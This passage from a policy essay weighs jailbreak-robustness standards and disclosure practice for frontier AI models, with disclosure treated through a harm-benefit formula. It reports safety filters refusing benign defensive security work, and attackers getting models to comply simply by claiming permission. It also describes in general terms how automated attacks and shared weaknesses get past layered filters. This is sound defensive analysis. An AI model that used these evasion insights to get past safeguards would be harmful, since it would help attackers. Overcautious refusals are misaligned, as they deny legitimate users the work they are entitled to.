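Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and an older model answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to DW, one of Lutnick's conditions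 was that Anthropic proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

The government therefore accepted less than perfect resistance. The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic said that making any model fully robust was probably impossible. Officials had a reasonable argument for acting quickly, because if the jailbreak had really given access to Mythos-level hacking, every day of delay could have helped an attacker. Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler later called the controls a step toward objective, government-wide standards. But in June there was no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government withdrew a model.

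A rule against all jailbreaks also gives developers bad incentives. If any finding can take a product off the market, a developer has reason to discourage outside testers and to argue that whatever they find isn't a jailbreak. The developer can also meet the rule more easily by removing useful abilities. The rule covers undiscovered attacks in principle, but a laboratory can report only that its own testers found none. Even a large random sample can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit will be above zero.

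### A floor of known attacks

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires only that a model resist common jailbreaks and easily found variations on them. Timm and colleagues argue that a full safety case needs detailed risk modelling. They think a minimum is much easier to set because developers can copy defences that other companies have already publicly described and deployed. A model that fails therefore lacks protection its developer could have added.

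Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. Suppose that experts could break 90 of 100 systems within a week, and that 40 of those 90 fail the floor while the other 60 systems all pass. A system that fails is then certain to be breakable, but 50 of the 60 that pass are breakable too, so passing only lowers the chance from 90% to 83%. These numbers are invented, but the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, which suggests that the real proportions could be similar.

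A regulator could reasonably use a floor to keep the worst products off the market. But it shouldn't let a company advertise a pass as proof of security, because the floor doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model's replies or any technique not on the list.

Developers can game a floor by training on the listed attacks. Timm and colleagues point out that their method could generate millions of prompts for developing safeguards. This would help if the resulting defences also stopped other attacks, but a model might learn to recognise only the method's 67 building blocks. Developers could also exploit the cut-off. If a jailbreak only just exceeds the 75% cut-off for counting as universal, a developer could turn a failure into a pass by blocking a single request, with almost no benefit to the public. Testers should therefore also publish the success rate of the best attack.

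A floor should apply separately to each type of harm, because an average could hide a lack of progress on some of them. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had similar or larger numbers in the other four domains.

### A minimum cost to break

If the pass mark is the minimum effort a successful attack must take, developers get credit for anything that makes an attacker's work harder, including better filters, stricter account checks and faster bans. Anthropic has a goal of this kind for universal jailbreaks. It tries to make them very hard to produce, while accepting that narrower ones will be easier to find.

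The minimum cost of finding a jailbreak should depend on how many people could share it once it is found. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find may be too expensive for one person, but if 100 people split the cost, each pays $140. The minimum should also rise with the harm the model's answers could do.

A developer can inflate the estimated cost of an attack by raising its prices or hiring testers with poor tools, and even an accurate estimate no longer holds once somebody finds a much cheaper method. A standard that sets a minimum cost therefore also needs rules for what happens after a new attack appears.

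### Limits by severity

When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below it. A standard could use the scale to set a pass mark by requiring developers to fix every jailbreak rated CJS-3 or CJS-4. Anthropic has not proposed this rule.

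Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at expert level, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- Breadth measures how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
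- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill at using language models an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The scorer adds these up to get a provisional level. If capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the total. Reviewers may raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it because a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix will be available soon, or because attackers could combine it with another open weakness. The ban on lowering levels protects a high score from later pressure to reduce it, but doesn't help if the first scorer was too lenient.

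*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, while a prompt that produces a harmless example already found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available on the day of scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it that month would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak with the same result would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

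This moving baseline makes sense for a single jailbreak, because blocking one source of help achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It works less well for a whole industry. Suppose ten models can all find a dangerous flaw once jailbroken. Each developer could point to the other nine and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers would lose the ability if all ten developers blocked their jailbreaks. A standard could avoid this by comparing each model only with tools that attackers can use without a jailbreak and that nobody can withdraw, such as older open-weight models.

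It also matters who does the scoring. Amazon's finding was CJS-0, with no capability gain, if Anthropic's tests were right, but it belonged near the top of the scale if the officials were right that it gave access to the abilities of Mythos 5. The two sides could have used the scale to see what they disagreed about, but the draft names no independent body to settle such a dispute. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and suggests moving the work to an industry body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

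Resilient Cyber also draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years the US government based repair deadlines largely on those scores, which don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to them. It has since switched to a decision method that considers more of the context. The draft jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because the same technique can be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers, so a standard would need to grade the deployment as well as the jailbreak.

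The scale covers only cybersecurity. Its baseline of scanners and other hacking tools has no direct equivalent in biology, where an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. A standard that covers several kinds of harm would need a separate scale for each, and a way to decide whether level 3 on one scale is as serious as level 3 on another.

### Planning for safeguards to fail

All four pass marks depend on judgements about future attacks, and experts may not agree even roughly on how likely those attacks are, a situation researchers call deep uncertainty. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that policies based on a single forecast tend to fail in this situation, because people either can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or trust it too much and have no plan when it turns out wrong.

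The alternative he describes, Robust Decision Making, is to test each possible policy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for one that works acceptably in most of them. For example, a regulator might compare a very strict pre-release test with a slightly easier one backed by a funded emergency plan. The strict test may do better if no new type of attack appears, but the second policy may do much better if one does. The regulator can prefer the second without agreeing on the exact odds of a new type of attack.

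Mengesha criticises AI companies' safety policies for concentrating on preventing failures and leaving the response to be worked out in a crisis, though he still considers prevention the best investment against the worst risks. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file response plans in advance. Each plan would state what event triggers action, what the organisation will do and what resources it has set aside. Organisations could lose a financial bond if they failed to act when a trigger occurred.

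The Fable 5 dispute is good evidence for this argument. Within a day of Amazon's report, officials and Anthropic were arguing by phone about how serious the finding was and who should do what. A plan filed in advance might have allowed a quick, limited response, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to an older model while CAISI checked it.

The registry is only a proposal, and it may not work in practice. Mengesha acknowledges that companies resist fixed triggers because these reduce their flexibility, and that triggers lose credibility if false alarms set them off too often. No one can list every scenario in advance, but a plan for "an unknown technique gives outsiders expert-level hacking help" could be useful even if no one knows what the technique will be.

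### Safety margins and the work they block

A safety margin blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that small mistakes by the filter are less likely to let a harmful one through. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its filters should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits, which is also part of security professionals' work. The filters should generally allow low-risk and benign requests, but the margin blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones. A jailbreak may therefore get past the filter but obtain only help that the margin was blocking. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this category.

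The cost of a wider margin depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest misses five harmful requests and refuses about 1,000 legitimate ones. If a wider margin raises those rates to 99% and 1%, the filter misses only one harmful request but refuses about 10,000 legitimate ones. Each additional harmful request it stops costs roughly 2,250 extra refusals. Most people would accept that to prevent a mass-casualty weapon, but not to prevent minor vandalism of a website. (The figures are only illustrative.)

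In cybersecurity, the refused work may itself prevent attacks. According to CyberScoop, the open letter's signatories said that Fable 5's filters had become a joke among security workers on launch day because they blocked basic defensive tasks. Resilient Cyber's author was moved to the older model for asking about recent research on jailbreaks. The classifier that ended the June dispute made this worse. Anthropic acknowledged that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but the company's announcement gave no figure for the increase.

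Passing a blocked request to a less capable model does less harm to legitimate users than refusing it, because they still get some help. Checking who users are could reduce the harm further. Anthropic says it will block high-risk professional work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A standard shouldn't prescribe one margin for everyone, but it should make developers report how often their safeguards block a fixed set of legitimate tasks. Otherwise a developer could improve its security score by making the product less useful.

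### Layers that fail together

Developers can also prepare for unknown attacks by using several safeguards, so that if an attack gets past one, another may stop it. Timm and colleagues compare this to designing a plane to land safely after losing an engine. They recommend screening the user's input, the model's reasoning and its output, using both the text and signals from inside the model.

The benefit of layering filters depends on whether they fail independently. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Now suppose 2% of attacks use a disguise that none of the filters can read. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but slightly more than 2% of attacks get past all three, about 20 times the rate for independent filters.

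Filters are likely to share weaknesses when a developer trains them on the same examples or builds them from the same model. A laboratory should therefore run the same attacks against each layer separately and then against the whole system. If many attacks get through every layer, the developer has less protection than the number of layers suggests. This test can't reveal a shared weakness to an attack that nobody has tried, so a standard should give extra credit only for layers that work in clearly different ways. For example, limits on what an agent can do protect a company's servers even if every text filter fails.

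### Monitoring and deadlines for fixes

Live monitoring can catch attacks that testers missed before release. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it says "carries real costs for us with customers". When a developer learns of a new technique, it can also search stored conversations for people who have already used it. Storing conversations takes away some of customers' privacy, so a standard that requires it should also limit how long the data is kept and who can read it.

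Finding an attack helps only if the developer responds quickly. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has not promised to finish a fix by any particular time. A standard should measure response time from when the developer receives a credible report, because measuring from confirmation would reward slow investigation.

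A minimum cost to break also means more when developers have a deadline for blocking jailbreaks. An attacker who spends $14,000 on a jailbreak that lasts 28 days pays $500 per day of use. If the developer blocks it after one day, the attacker has paid the full $14,000 for that day.

It makes sense to set separate deadlines for containing a jailbreak and for repairing the weakness behind it. A developer can often contain a jailbreak quickly by temporarily widening the safety margin or by sending certain requests to an older model. A proper repair takes longer, and a rushed one may block more legitimate work than necessary. A standard might allow 24 hours to contain a critical jailbreak and 30 days to repair the weakness. Those limits are arbitrary, and a standards body should adjust them after seeing how long real repairs take.

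### Expiry dates and retesting

A pass should expire even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers' tools improve. The standard should set the validity period together with the margin above the threshold. Suppose the cost of breaking a system halves every six months, and the standard requires it to stay above $20,000 for a year. The system must then withstand an $80,000 attack on the day of the test. If the certificate lasts only six months, $40,000 is enough. Nobody knows how fast the cost will fall, and it may drop suddenly, so it is safer to keep the validity period short than to rely on a precise formula.

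Changes to the model, its filters or the tools it can use should trigger a retest before the expiry date. Some events outside the company should also trigger one, such as a new type of attack that works on a comparable system, a much cheaper attack tool, or a confirmed severe jailbreak. Mengesha recommends that triggers also include measures of harm in society, because technical tests may miss how people use a model.

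Not every trigger calls for a full test. If a new technique breaks a competitor's model, a laboratory can first try that technique alone and repeat the whole test only if it works. The developer shouldn't decide alone whether a trigger has occurred, since it has the most to lose from a failed retest.

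## Deciding how much attack detail to publish

A robustness test gives the laboratory information that would help developers repair a system and help attackers break it. The laboratory can choose how much to publish and can send different versions to different readers. The best choice depends mostly on how much attackers already know and how quickly defenders can respond.

### The ladder of attack fidelity

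The table lists seven levels of attack fidelity, from the least exact to the most.

| What the laboratory publishes | Defenders who gain | Attackers who gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Users and regulators, who can question the developer | Very few, though they learn that a search could succeed |
| Which systems it affects and how severe it is | Customers, who can switch products or take precautions | Those choosing a target |
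| The class of technique | Other developers, who can check their own systems | Experts who can build their own version |
| A template with the harmful request left blank | Developers and researchers who train filters | People with some skill, who can fill in a request and adjust the wording |
| Working prompts | The affected developer, which can reproduce the failure and check its repair | Anyone who can copy and paste, until the developer blocks the prompts |
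| Harmful outputs | Specialists checking whether the answers are accurate | Anyone who wants the information, with or without the model |
| An automated tool | Testers who want to try many variations on many systems | People with little skill, who can generate new variations after each repair |

The order isn't strict. A single harmful output, such as a method for making a weapon, could do more damage than a tool that only makes a chatbot swear, because a developer can block a prompt but nobody can recall a published method. For a universal jailbreak, there is also little difference between publishing the template and publishing the working prompt, because a reader can often turn one into the other by replacing the request.

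Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the information but could not have discovered it themselves. The best experts gain little because they could have found the technique on their own, and the least capable attackers gain little because they can't apply it.

Each additional level of published detail helps less skilled people carry out an attack. If only a handful of people in the world could have made a discovery, publishing even the general idea also helps nearly every expert who wants to misuse it.

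### Details of defences

Developers must also decide how much to publish about their safeguards. Revealing that a filter exists and which topics it covers lets legitimate users plan around it, but also shows attackers which topics it leaves open. A description of the design lets other companies copy it, but skilled attackers can prepare for each layer. Error rates help buyers compare products, though attackers can use them to pick the weakest one. The exact rules and training examples let both outside researchers and attackers look for gaps. Publishing the filter itself reveals the most, because anyone can then test attacks on a private copy without the developer noticing.

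The classic argument for openness comes from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An open design lets independent experts find its flaws, and if a key leaks, users can change the key and keep the system.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fully apply to learned filters, because they have no separate key. The weights are both the design and the secret, and replacing them requires retraining the filter. An attacker who probes a filter may also learn whether a change to the prompt brought it closer to getting through, while a wrong guess at a cipher's key rules out only that key.

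Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from research on fake news, in which researchers built Grover, a model that writes false articles, and a system to detect them. When the researchers discarded every article the system caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they also trained the system on many of those. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as one reason not to make a detection system freely available.

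Secrecy slows attackers down but doesn't reliably stop them. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attack on Anthropic's deployed filters without using the filters' internal workings. The attack got past the filters 92% to 100% of the time on 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. The researchers work at Anthropic, so they had little reason to exaggerate the attack's success.

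A standard could reasonably require developers to publish their safeguards' general design and measured error rates, but let them withhold weights, exact rules and thresholds. Testers should still assume that attackers know the design. This openness has already helped, since FAR.AI could set its minimum only because some companies had publicly described their defences.

### Comparing harm prevented with harm added

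From a security point of view, a laboratory should publish at a given level of detail if the resulting repairs would prevent more harm than new attackers would add. The comparison has these terms:

- *q* is the chance that attackers already have the technique.
- *P* is the number of attacks that publication would prevent if they do have it, by alerting defenders whom the laboratory can reach only through public release.
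- *r* is the number of successful attacks per day by newcomers who learn the technique from the publication.
- *d* is the number of days until defenders have a repair in place.
- *U* is the number of further attacks on systems that nobody will repair, such as abandoned products built on open-weight models.
- *s* is the severity, measured as the average harm per attack.

The net benefit of publishing is then

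*s* × [*q* × *P* − (1 − *q*) × (*r* × *d* + *U*)]

*P* doesn't include the affected developer, because the laboratory can inform that developer privately. A common mistake is to count the developer's repair as a benefit of publishing. For simplicity, the formula also covers only the cases where all the relevant attackers have the technique or none do.

Suppose a laboratory finds a template that makes customer-service assistants reveal other customers' data. Thousands of small businesses use such assistants, and the laboratory has no list of them. The numbers that follow are invented. There is a 40% chance that attackers already have the template. If they do, publishing it would prevent 40 thefts over the next year. If they don't, publishing it would lead new attackers to commit two thefts a day for the ten days that businesses need to protect themselves. Each theft does $10,000 of harm.

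The expected harm prevented is 0.4 × 40 × $10,000, or $160,000. The expected harm added is 0.6 × 20 × $10,000, or $120,000. Publishing the template therefore reduces expected harm by $40,000 compared with publishing nothing, but a small change in these estimates could reverse that.

| Term | Value in the example | Silence becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers already have the template | 40% | Below about 33% |
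| Days until businesses are protected | 10 | More than 13 |
| Thefts prevented by reaching these businesses | 40 | Fewer than 30 |
| Thefts from assistants that nobody will repair | 0 | 7 or more |
| Harm per theft | $10,000 | No value changes the answer |

The estimate in the fourth row could most easily be wrong. If a few businesses still have abandoned assistants running on old open-weight models, and newcomers steal from one of them each week, that adds about 50 thefts a year. The expected added harm would then rise from $120,000 to $420,000, and the laboratory should keep the template private.

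Severity can't change whether publishing raises or lowers expected harm, because it multiplies both the harm publishing causes and the harm it prevents. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly expect greater potential harm to amplify the effect of disclosure, whether good or bad. Severity still matters when the other numbers are guesses, because a wrong decision does more harm. It also affects how much weight to give benefits outside security, such as holding companies to account. Those benefits might justify publishing if the expected increase in harm is small, but not if it is catastrophic.

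The laboratory should also compare different levels of detail. Suppose it published only the class of technique. Businesses might prevent 30 thefts instead of 40, while newcomers, who would have to work out the template themselves, might commit one theft every two days. Publishing would then prevent $120,000 of harm and add $30,000, for a net benefit of $90,000, more than twice that of publishing the template.

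Open-weight models need separate treatment depending on who runs them, because an attack's transfer to these models matters most when the victim runs the model and the attacker doesn't. People who run a model themselves can remove its trained refusals, so a published jailbreak gives them little. But an outsider can't retrain the copy inside a company's customer-service assistant, and a published prompt might be the only way to attack it.

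Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking which publication decision one would want the whole field to adopt. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument because everyone in the field could use it as an excuse.

The chance that attackers already have a technique is probably the hardest factor to estimate. Evidence that they are using it would show that they have it. Without such evidence, the discoverability score in Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a rough indication, provided that the scorer rates how easy the technique was to discover before publication.

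### Whether publication protects AI as well as software

Many AI researchers took their views on publication from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before telling the public. The comparison became prominent in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

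Critics used the same comparison to argue for more openness. Grover's makers published the code for their fake-news generator, and later its weights, arguing that malicious people could build one anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show how easily an attacker could copy it. One of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI waited several months.

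Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing flaws often works for software. Programmers can usually write a repair within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway. But these conditions don't hold everywhere. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The owners had no simple remedy except to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have been worse, because that knowledge helps people build bombs but doesn't help them build better shelters.

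Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is often less like software than its practitioners assume, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals once faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. No software update can remove that habit. A detector might recognise the fake, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls. They tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security.

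Jailbreaks are a partial exception, although Shevlane and Dafoe's paper doesn't discuss them. The developer of a hosted model can protect every customer at once by changing its filters, so by the paper's criteria a jailbreak resembles a software flaw. The resemblance is weaker when the developer blocks one version of an attack but not the mechanism behind it, and there is none when the attack works on models that nobody maintains. A laboratory should therefore decide case by case whether to apply the rules for software flaws.

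Publishing attack details also puts pressure on companies to fix flaws quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some researchers publish for this reason, but they consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. Publishing only the flaw's existence and severity would create much of the same pressure at less risk. A developer might dismiss a claim that lacks details, though, so the researcher needs backing from a credible third party who has seen the evidence.

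### How fast developers can block a known technique

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that detailed reports help defenders. The researchers gave a defence one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and the researchers trained a filter on the results. The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the strategies the defence had seen and more than 15 for new variants of them. Without the generated examples, the average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the filter had all of them. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

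This is a good argument for sending working prompts to developers but a poor one for publishing them, because the defence required only one example, which could have been shared privately. If the same attack works on several companies' models, each company needs the example, and the laboratory can usually contact them all.

Peng and colleagues also explain when a quick repair isn't enough. It works only if someone notices the attack and the developer updates the system before much harm occurs. Relying on this may be acceptable when an attacker needs a long series of answers, but not when a single answer could cause a disaster. The researchers also warn that attackers who know how a particular rapid-response system works might design attacks to evade it.

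Later results are encouraging for gradual changes in attacks, but less so for completely new attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the filter every week on its own labels reduced the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless queries wrongly flagged.

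That worked because public jailbreaks changed slowly. For completely new ones, Piet and colleagues needed a second method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets the model to answer other harmful questions. It caught some attacks that the filter missed, but it missed more overall (4.1%) and raised more false alarms. The data are old, and the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter or try to get around it, so the figures are probably too optimistic for attacks today.

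Complex attacks also take longer to block. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, but sometimes as many as 38. Against the more complex attacks, the filter's success rate often levelled off lower. The filter in *DARWIN* (2026), which trains continuously against an evolving automated attacker, caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks. That beat the other filters in the comparison, but an attacker who can keep trying might still find something among the 5% it missed.

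Companies disagree with outside researchers about how quickly they can fix jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google opposes special programmes for disclosing jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

They may be talking about different kinds of repair. Anthropic took less than three weeks to release a filter against the technique Amazon had reported, but making the underlying model resistant could take much longer. When a laboratory estimates *d*, it should say which kind of repair it means.

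Timm and colleagues show that attacks can still work when developers block exact prompts but not the mechanisms behind them. They took most of their building blocks from public papers, code, forums, chat servers and social media, and rewritten versions still broke two of the four leading models. The other two resisted, so defences against these mechanisms existed, but public discussion had not led every company to adopt them. The result also means that a skilled team can do a lot knowing only the class of technique, so publishing even that carries some risk.

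### What real attackers need

*Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's security research group, Talos, examined logs that criminals and other attackers left when using AI models. Most attackers claimed to have permission, and the models usually complied. The researchers found no sophisticated attempts to disguise requests. When one model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which carried out the request.

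A complicated new jailbreak would add little for attackers like these, because they already get what they want. Publishing the general finding that claims of permission work was also fairly safe. Attackers plainly knew this already, while many of the businesses that rely on the models' safeguards probably didn't.

The study doesn't show that detailed publication is harmless. Cisco's researchers found the logs because the attackers had exposed them by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so the study may have missed more careful attackers. If developers make their models reject unsupported claims of permission, less skilled attackers will need a better method, which a published template could supply. Cisco Talos also found that skill limited what people achieved. Novices produced working malware with few functions and struggled to improve it,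 while experts built highly effective tools.

Jailbreaks may do little to reduce a capable model's usefulness, so publishing one may help attackers more than some people have hoped. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of science questions. The jailbreaks lowered the score of a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by an average of 33.1%, but they lowered the score of the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 by only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. The strongest automated attack lowered that model's score by just 2%.

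Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable, and decisions about publication shouldn't rely on this either. The loss of capability may still offer some protection on long tasks. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, a few of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. But that experiment used a special version of Opus 4.6, and the main tests used multiple-choice questions, which are a rough substitute for real harmful projects.

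### Redacted reports and vetted readers

FAR.AI handles these conflicting needs by producing two versions of its report. The public version gives the results for each model and domain, the method, and the broad families of technique. It shortens examples of harmful answers and identifies techniques only by number in a chart of which ones raise the success rate most. The affected companies saw the full version first. Vetted outsiders, such as governments and established researchers, can request it through a form that asks for their name, organisation and intended use.

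On the ladder, the public gets roughly the first three levels, and vetted readers can get more. This fits the evidence well, since Peng and colleagues found that a defender needs very few examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend a similar division for the confidentiality agreements that researchers sign with AI companies. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work at a high level once the developer had repaired the flaw or an embargo had ended. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this isn't independent support for its practice.)

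Vetting readers has weaknesses too. If 50 organisations hold the full report and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Vetting can also exclude good newcomers, who are harder to identify than established researchers and may be the ones to notice a mistake. A laboratory could reduce both problems by giving each reader only what that reader needs. For example, a company checking its own repair needs the prompts that broke its model, but not those that broke a competitor's.

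A standard could make the first three levels the default for public reports once the flaw is repaired or an embargo ends. It could also require the laboratory to send working prompts to every affected developer immediately. Harmful outputs should go only to specialists who need to check them, and automated tools only to vetted testers. The laboratory could depart from these defaults if it recorded its estimate for each term in the comparison. For instance, it might publish a template if attackers were already using it widely and thousands of businesses could protect themselves only by seeing it. Some laboratories will withhold prompts to keep a test usable, but they should record that reason separately because it is unrelated to whether the prompts are dangerous.

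### The dispute over cryptographic weaknesses

In December 2026 governments and companies faced the same choice over a much larger flaw. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies' joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

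The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, published a warning on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes it as calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But in a joint notice the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

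The dispute is about research as well as publication. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. It adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The NSA has since disputed these reports and says it isn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

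Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. Their statement announced no pause in the search for weaknesses. They defend continuing it because early discovery gives defenders time to act and because American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

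Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, takes a similar position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

Withholding the attack methods looks right. A repair exists, but banks, governments and device makers may need years to install it, so *d* is very large. Only a public warning could reach them all, and they can act on one without knowing how the attack works, because the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards in any case. But the companies haven't named the affected algorithms either, so an organisation with hundreds of systems can't tell which to replace first, and Bitcoin's owners don't know whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected.

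A pause in research is harder to justify with the same comparison. It would reduce the dangerous knowledge a spy could steal, which matters a lot if the companies' security is weak. But if other countries are likely to find the weaknesses anyway, a pause would mainly delay the people trying to warn everyone else. The public evidence doesn't show how close anyone else is to finding them, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the NSA's reported request was reasonable.

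## Reporting flaws and sharing them between developers

A laboratory has to give the full details of a flaw to the people who can repair it, whatever it tells the public. Software researchers do this through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the affected developers first and the public after an agreed time. AI companies have copied parts of this system, but a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak may still have nobody to report it to, or may have to agree to keep quiet about it before reporting it.

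### The software model

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to learn from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 it has accepted reports of software vulnerabilities and worked with all the affected companies to fix them. It arranges embargoes and publishes an advisory once the companies have released their fixes. No single company controls the process, so none can suppress a finding indefinitely. A shared catalogue called CVE, which began in 1999, gives each flaw a number so that companies can tell whether they are discussing the same one.

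*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this system fits AI badly. An outsider can usually inspect the faulty part of a program, but AI companies tend to keep their models and data secret, so outsiders struggle to reproduce or verify a flaw. Most software vulnerabilities are also fairly well defined, whereas an attack on AI often works on many models, and it may be unclear which company is responsible for the weakness behind it.

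A flaw in an AI model may also have no single fix. A developer may block one version of a jailbreak without removing the mechanism that makes it work, so it is hard to say when the flaw is fixed and the embargo can end.

Bieringer and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they conclude that applying the existing methods to AI is "doomed to fail". They propose that an independent third party oversee reports and guide the people affected. CERT/CC already does much the same, and it has begun to take reports about AI. A neutral coordinator suits AI well, but the rule that secrecy ends once a flaw is repaired does not, so AI researchers need a different rule for ending secrecy, such as a fixed date.

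### Deciding whether it is a flaw

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets weapons-related answers from Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. This example applies real rules to an invented jailbreak.

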